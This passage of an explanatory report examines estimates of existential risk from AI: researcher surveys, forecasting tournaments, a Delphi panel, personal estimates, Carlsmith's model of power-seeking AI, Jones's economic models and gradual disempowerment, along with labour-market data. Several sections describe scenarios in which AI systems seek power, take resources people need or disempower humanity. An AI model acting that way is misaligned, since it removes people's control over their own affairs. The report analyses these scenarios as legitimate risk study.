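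The requirement of a deliberate objective is also questionable. It is reasonable for the methods RAND studied, since producing hundreds of megatons of a banned gas would have to be deliberate. In Baum's scenarios, though, people die because an AI system takes resources they need and uses them for something else, which requires no intent to kill. RAND's study is good evidence that a sudden extinction would be very difficult to carry out. It is much weaker evidence about a slow extinction after a takeover, and it does not cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose all power over their own affairs.

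## Expert surveys, forecasts and personal estimates

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can work out the probability of one from past cases. Researchers have instead asked people for their estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe that range from 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist) to effectively zero (LeCun).

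### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

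The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. News reports mostly omitted this range. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all variations on a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines also left out disempowerment, which people might survive.

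AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the same general question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the extinction question, about half the respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter gave at least 25 per cent.

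The doubled median may overstate how much opinion changed, because people asked for a probability like this tend to pick round numbers. Few say 7 per cent, so the median can stay at 5 per cent for years and then jump to 10 when a modest share of respondents change their minds. The mean rose by only about two points. The answers are also older than their publication date suggests, since the researchers gave them well before the attack on Hugging Face.

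### Superforecasters and AI experts

AI researchers know the technology but have no particular record of predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought subject experts and skilled forecasters together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams for several months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

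The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among experts.

The months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group finished with a median estimate of about 20 per cent, and the sceptics with about 0.1 per cent. The two groups expected fairly similar things of the next few years and disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards, which is probably why neither side could produce evidence that persuaded the other.

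### How a lower threshold produces a higher number

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for a much nearer date. It reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel several times and show its members one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panel consisted of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, questioned between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts who felt qualified to judge it assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. The average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies took no further measures. The highest averages were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.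 Both fell to 12 per cent under "pragmatic mitigations".

These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the Delphi study counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost the United States about $125 billion in 2005, would have met the cost threshold. If Amodei's botnet appeared and did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, the Delphi experts who had predicted a catastrophe would be right, but this would not confirm AI researchers' predictions of extinction or disempowerment.

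| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |

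Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of earlier forecasting tournaments, in which forecasters estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, the same deadline as in their own study. But those forecasters were considering a catastrophe that killed some 800 million people.

The 18 risks also can't be added together, because they overlap. A virus designed with the help of AI could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability, so the experts may have had the same disaster in mind for several of the risks. If the risks were instead independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 per cent.

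The panel's figures are also means, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2 per cent and a tenth says 90, the mean is 10.8 per cent, although nine of the ten think the event very unlikely. Saeri's team reports that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic end of the scale.

### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked a second random group, of 661 researchers, how likely it was that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The first question covered extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10 per cent, compared with 5 for the broader question, and the mean was 19.4 per cent, compared with 16.2. Mentioning a specific route to disaster apparently makes the disaster easier to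 imagine. A third version, with a limit of 100 years, had a median of 5 per cent, the same as the broader question with no time limit.

The researchers' dates for powerful AI depend even more on the wording of the question. In 2023 they gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need 69 more years to do every job. In the 2024 round the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

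The most extreme example comes from a survey of American college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Grace's team reports that their estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put, which is roughly the difference between 5 per cent and one in 20 million. Those who first saw the odds of some very rare events gave much lower answers. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, and Grace's team suspects they would be harder to sway, but their answers are still not precise enough to distinguish 5 per cent from 10 per cent.

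### The effect of who answers

In the 2023 survey, 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and in 2024 about 10 per cent did. Those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The organisers checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, and AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. But while such a check can compare response rates between professors and students, or between Europe and Asia, it can't easily do so between people who fear AI and people who don't, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply.

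The Delphi panel is probably skewed even more towards people who worry about AI. Its organisers looked for people who work on AI harms, some of whom volunteered, and each expert judged only the risks in their own field. A specialist in AI-designed weapons, for example, presumably chose the subject because it seemed dangerous.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a debate on the subject at Harvard, using almost the same question as the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. In six Western countries polled in September 2026, 12 per cent of the public agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

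AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates of them. One explanation is that the arguments are good and persuade people who study them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that people who are already frightened are more likely to study the arguments. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between the two, but the tournament is some evidence against the first, because its superforecasters spent months considering the arguments and stayed unconvinced.

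### When chatbots agree

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, word for word. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers' answers in 2023 had varied five times as much.

The average of the 241 answers has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points only if the answers are independent. They probably aren't, because the models learned from much of the same text, which may well include the question and the published results. In 18 per cent of cases, the explanation mentions surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Many of the answers probably repeat the same sources, as newspapers do when they reprint an agency report. Kauk warns that chatbots may convey a consensus that doesn't exist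 among people.

Some results are harder to explain as an echo. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether capable models have begun to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, and says the data are consistent with that idea but do not establish it. Another possible explanation is that companies train their expensive models differently. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although one might expect them to if models were reporting on their own growing abilities.

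People also influence one another's answers. The Delphi experts saw histograms of the panel's earlier answers before they revised their own, and their forms already contained what they had answered last time. This helps someone who has misread a definition, but it can also draw people towards the middle without giving them new knowledge. Agreement after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had not seen each other's answers.

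### Personal estimates

Hinton's best-known numbers partly reflect other people's opinions, by his own account. In 2024 he said that he personally thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but that 10 to 20 per cent took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it" just before he repeated the figure.

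The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Hubinger also puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He presents this as a sincere belief, but his concern is with future models. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low".

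A deadline greatly changes the meaning of such an estimate. A 10 per cent chance in ten years is about 1 per cent a year, and if that rate continued for a century, the total chance would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. The rate would be unlikely to stay constant, because people would either learn to control the systems or fail to. Still, Hubinger and Hinton are describing a much greater risk than the surveyed researchers who gave 10 per cent with no deadline.

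Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives both figures and notes that Irving named no period. Williams's overall estimate could be lower than Irving's. If he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown and that a slowdown would remove the danger, it would be 35 per cent.

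Other prominent warnings give no probability. Common Dreams reports that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon that plenty of researchers fear their own work could wipe out humanity, and added that his job had been to think about how to prevent it. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Soares and Yudkowsky claim in their book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies, which leaves open how likely anyone is to build it.

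Carlsmith is unusual in having shown his working. In the report on power-seeking AI that he wrote in 2021, he estimated six probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced skills (65 per cent). People have strong incentives to build them (80). Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40). Some of the dangerous ones seek power in harmful ways (65), they end up disempowering humanity (40), and that is an existential catastrophe (95). The product is

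0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or 5 per cent. Readers can see where they disagree, which nobody can do with a coin toss. But small changes add up. If the first five probabilities were each ten points higher, the result would be 12 per cent. Carlsmith himself later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### Hype and distraction

Many of the people with high estimates work for AI companies or used to, and some critics suspect that their warnings are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful and powerful products attract investors. Mary Phuong is open to this suspicion because she works for Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of AI companies, including Phuong, Irving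 and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and that Nanda gives an estimate of at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high". According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the group is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

Baum answers the charge of hype by saying that companies usually play down the risks of what they sell. Tobacco and oil companies did so for decades. Coxon says the same of his former employers, whose executives, by his account, choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. Nobody else can check his account of those private conversations. AI companies also fit Baum's rule poorly, since several of their leaders have signed statements about extinction. A warning can be sincere and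 still help the company, for instance if it leads to rules that large firms can afford to follow and small ones can't.

The surveys are better evidence on this point than statements by the companies' leaders. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented in its 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less. The respondents still gave a mean of 18.3 per cent, and most of them have no frontier model to sell. Hype in the news may still have influenced them. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

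Discussions of extinction don't seem to distract experts from present harms. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of worsening inequality. When the Delphi panel's members each chose their three greatest worries, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27 per cent, and the concentration of power and disinformation followed closely. These results cover only experts. Politicians have less time for the subject, but Swoboda's team found little sign of distraction among them either.

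### Can anyone forecast something that has never happened?

In a July 2024 newsletter post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI lack the sound basis they would need to play a role in policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. Nor is there a theory of AI from which to calculate the risk, as astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

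They also doubt that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions carries over to rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance. There is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens, in which case her record would look no better than that of somebody who said 0.1 per cent. If humanity did go extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

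Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting and that the framing effects count against the accuracy of the answers. But they point out that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly good, and that people have nothing better than educated guesses to go on. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but not a mistake that everyone makes, and the people in these surveys have read the same arguments and one another's numbers.

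A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid a judgement by refusing to name a number, because permitting or banning the training of a new model implies a view on whether the risk is acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some policies, such as better computer security, are sensible at almost any probability of catastrophe. That is true of policies with few drawbacks, but it doesn't settle whether to stop training larger models, which would be a serious mistake if the probability were 0.01 per cent and an obvious precaution if it were 50 per cent.

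### Which way the forecasts have missed

Forecasts about the next few years can at least be scored. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

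The 2023 survey may contain a larger error of the same kind. Researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warns that some of the results could contain mistakes, but if even a few meet the journals' standard, the forecast was almost two decades too late.

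The date by which researchers give machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060, then 2047, then 2042 in later surveys. Forecasters who use the available information well shouldn't keep revising in the same direction, because they would notice the pattern and allow for it. However, there were only three revisions, and the first was only one year. In 2023, the predictions for 11 of 32 individual tasks had moved later.

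Experts have tended to underestimate what AI will be able to do, but they have sometimes overestimated its effects on the world. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, yet radiologists are still in demand. A catastrophe requires both a capable system and large effects outside the laboratory, so the first error would tend to make experts' estimates of the risk too low, and the second would tend to make them too high.

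The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show whether the more worried forecasters are more reliable than the less worried ones. Researchers also seem to treat how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as fairly separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

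## Economic models and labour-market data

The surveys asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is. Economists have more often studied how AI will affect work and incomes, and a few have calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for AI's benefits.

### The economists' statement

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a short statement that Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed in full. The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The only specific risk they name is large-scale job displacement, but they also see an opportunity for major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that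 steer AI towards complementing people.

The statement doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or inequality, although one of the organisers, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, warns in the accompanying press release that AI could severely concentrate wealth. The release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), gives the number of Nobel laureates among the signatories as 16, while Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts* gives it as 15.

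Two days later almost 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. Axios attributed this to the statement's tight and vague wording. An economist can agree that AI "could" displace workers on a large scale and still think it probably won't. A month earlier the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about jobs. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. Some signatories have a stake in the industry. Anton Korinek, another organiser, is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

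John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers can't steer a technology whose effects they don't know, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, signed because he thinks the companies are already steering. He regards their pursuit of artificial general intelligence as in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

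### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

The formal work on extinction comes mainly from Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers a society that can choose how long to use an AI technology. Each year of use makes everyone richer but carries a risk of human extinction.

If society uses the AI for T years, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). The yearly risk of extinction is δ, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy their new level of consumption for ever. Society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

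e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The function u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. Calculus then gives a rule for when to continue:

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The left side is the loss from one more year of AI and the right side is the benefit. The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists infer it from how much money people accept to take on a higher risk of dying, or pay to reduce that risk. A typical American figure is $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption in Jones's example is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is roughly 6.

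Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10 per cent a year, five times America's usual rate. If δ is 1 per cent, another year of AI costs 6 per cent of a year's consumption and adds 10 per cent, so society should continue. If δ is 2 per cent, the cost rises to 12 per cent, which exceeds the gain, so society should never start.

How long to continue in the first case depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10. Jones uses a standard utility function:

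u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 1, then v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as today. Getting there takes 40 years, and the model implies that society should accept the chance of extinction along the way, which is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

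If γ is 2, utility becomes 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today, after 4.5 years and a 4 per cent risk. This happens early because utility can rise only a little. It is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7. No amount of wealth can make life more than a sixth better, so it makes little sense to risk life for more wealth.

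Poorer people have more to gain from AI. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and so would continue with AI even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent, which the average American should refuse. A single global decision about AI would therefore impose one group's preferred level of risk on everyone else.

Jones also built a version in which society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

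| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is close to 1, infinite wealth justifies a far higher risk than longer lives do. If γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra cars do. A society with γ at 2 should accept a 29 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

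In Jones's model, caring more about the future makes society more cautious if AI only raises consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, future generations would live longer too, and in one case the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This result is better read as a reason to question the method than as advice. The model adds up everyone's wellbeing, and treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that giving extinction more weight could lower the acceptable risk.

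The model also can't help anyone estimate how likely extinction is, because Jones has to put in a value for δ before he gets any result. He calls his own values "completely made up".

### How much should society spend on safety?

In the first model, society can only use the AI or refuse it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build it anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Part of the danger he considers comes from chatbots. In slides for a talk on the paper, Jones (2025) gives the example of a bad actor who uses a future version of Claude or GPT to design a very lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms.

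He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, to limit the deaths. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year, provided the money works.

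Nobody knows whether spending money would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years. He also assumes that half of that risk would remain however much was spent, and that spending a total of one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67 per cent. This counts only people alive today. If society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

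Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending reduced it too little. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones in an interview as saying that he can't name the exact right number.

Standard economics can support either a very large safety programme or none, depending on which survey forecast of the risk is used. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent by 2100 comes to about 0.05 per cent a decade if the risk is spread evenly. With Jones's other baseline values, the optimal spending in the model is then zero, because spending is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 0.25 per cent. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent would justify spending roughly 5 per cent of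 GDP a year.

According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown that it may be best for society to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and the companies adopting it don't bear all of them. Their argument doesn't depend on a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

### Losing influence without a takeover

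Jones treats extinction as a single event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower catastrophe, similar to Baum's gradual scenario but more detailed, in which no AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People can vote, strike and boycott, but institutions also have to keep them fed, educated and fairly cooperative because they depend on their work, and AI could end that dependence.

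In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Businesses produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff and human decisions lose to companies that don't. Wages then shrink, money moves to whoever, or whatever, controls the AI, and businesses produce what those controllers want instead.

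Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that impoverishes its citizens loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, which need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be in a similar position.

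They treat culture as an evolutionary process. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. People may also come to prefer AI friends and advisers, which are endlessly patient, and form much of their view of the world through them.

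These institutions might fail to correct one another. For example, voters could demand that the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would solve an economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their money on influencing voters and lawmakers.

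In the milder outcome, people are comfortable, perhaps rich, but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Extinction comes only at the end of this process, and Kulveit's team calls it plausible without estimating its probability.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of societies sliding towards disaster include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also contain movements, parties and conflicts that counteract the decline. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so the expectation of powerful AI may cause upheaval before the AI itself does. He concludes that many futures with AI are possible besides a steady decline.

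Kulveit and colleagues anticipate resistance but expect competition to defeat it, because the firms and countries that hold back will fall behind. Historical evidence favours Jedlička's position as long as employers still need workers. Trade unions won shorter hours and safer factories largely because they could stop production. Full automation would take away that power, so resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late.

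People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, through shares or a public fund. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, and ownership protects people only if courts enforce it. The scenario requires AI to replace most human work, and labour economists can help assess whether it is close to doing so.

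### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu expects much less from AI than Jones assumes. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how far AI would raise productivity in the United States over ten years. Studies suggested that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the tasks in the economy, and that companies could profitably automate about 23 per cent of those within the decade. Experiments with early tools implied cost savings of around 14.4 per cent on each such task. Multiplying the three gives

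0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a gain of about 0.66 per cent over the whole ten years. Acemoglu lowered it to 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks, on which AI does best. Jones's growth rate of 10 per cent a year would multiply consumption by 2.7 over the same period.

His inputs were based on the chatbots of 2023, and later models can do much more. But even if AI could affect twice as many tasks, and companies could profitably automate twice the share of them, the gain would still be only about 2.7 per cent. For AI to cause anything like a new Industrial Revolution, it would have to do something the formula leaves out, such as making scientific discoveries that create whole industries. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether AI will speed up invention.

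Small benefits also weaken the case for taking risks. A gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years is about 0.07 per cent a year, and Jones's rule would then allow a yearly extinction risk of only about 0.01 per cent. Such weak AI would presumably be less dangerous too. Jones notes that the AI most likely to make people enormously richer is also the most likely to threaten them.

The harms Acemoglu describes don't require AI to be very capable. In *Harms of AI* (2021) he warned that companies could use it to collect data that gives them power over customers, to automate work too eagerly, and to damage the political discussion that democracy relies on. A machine only slightly cheaper than a worker can still replace the worker, while society gains almost nothing. He argued that these harms result from how people choose to develop and use AI, and that they could choose differently. Lichtenberg (2026),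 in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Acemoglu still finds much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless" but is now more worried about near-term disruption.

### Are young workers losing out?

The best-known evidence of disruption comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who helped organise the July statement, and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to compare jobs such as programming and customer service, where AI can do many of the tasks, with jobs where it can do few. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed jobs relative to the less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly.

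The gap has since grown to 19 per cent, according to the headline of a revised version with more data, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released in August 2026. The same headline reports "No Widespread Displacement". Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, shows employment of young people in exposed jobs shrinking by over 4 per cent a year while the overall labour market looks calm.

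A relative gap of 19 per cent can arise even when fewer than 19 in every hundred jobs are lost. If employment fell from 100 to 93 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 115 elsewhere, the gap would be 19 per cent, although employment in exposed jobs had fallen by only seven per cent.

Interest rates are another possible explanation. They rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Employers who want to shrink usually start by hiring fewer beginners, so any slump in programming would affect young workers first, whatever its cause. The Canaries paper tries to account for this by comparing different jobs within the same company over the same months, so that a bad year for the whole company couldn't produce the gap. This doesn't fully rule out interest rates, because a company short of money may well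 cut new software projects before it cuts jobs such as cleaning.

The Budget Lab at Yale, which looked at the entire labour market, found in 2025 that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after earlier technologies such as the internet, and that some of the change had started before ChatGPT. This is consistent with the Canaries result, because employment can fall among a small group of young workers without much effect on national totals. But the Budget Lab's finding makes widespread displacement by that date very unlikely.

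Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure, according to Lichtenberg. Two use records of what people do with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The others use experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's own ratings of its usefulness, and mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. The gap an analysis finds may therefore depend on whether it measures exposure by what AI could do or by how often workers use it.

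AI probably explains part of the gap, because interest rates can't easily explain why it was still widening in 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, or why older colleagues weren't affected. A harder start to their careers harms young programmers, but that harm is far smaller than the displacement the July statement warned of, and smaller still than people losing their influence over the economy.

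### What a break in the trend would look like

Labour-market data that show little disruption so far do not rule out a sudden change later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection, inspired by the work of Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. As long as machines can't do some essential task, the people who do it become more valuable, because everything else is cheap and plentiful. Once too few such tasks remain to employ everybody, workers have to compete with the machines on price. Wages would therefore rise in the early years whether AI ends up complementing people or replacing them.

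Productivity figures can mislead too. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues have described a J-curve, in which measured productivity can dip before it rises. Companies that adopt a major new technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, and statisticians count that spending but not the value of what it builds. Light use at work, which Narayanan described, would also produce weak productivity data even if the tools were excellent.

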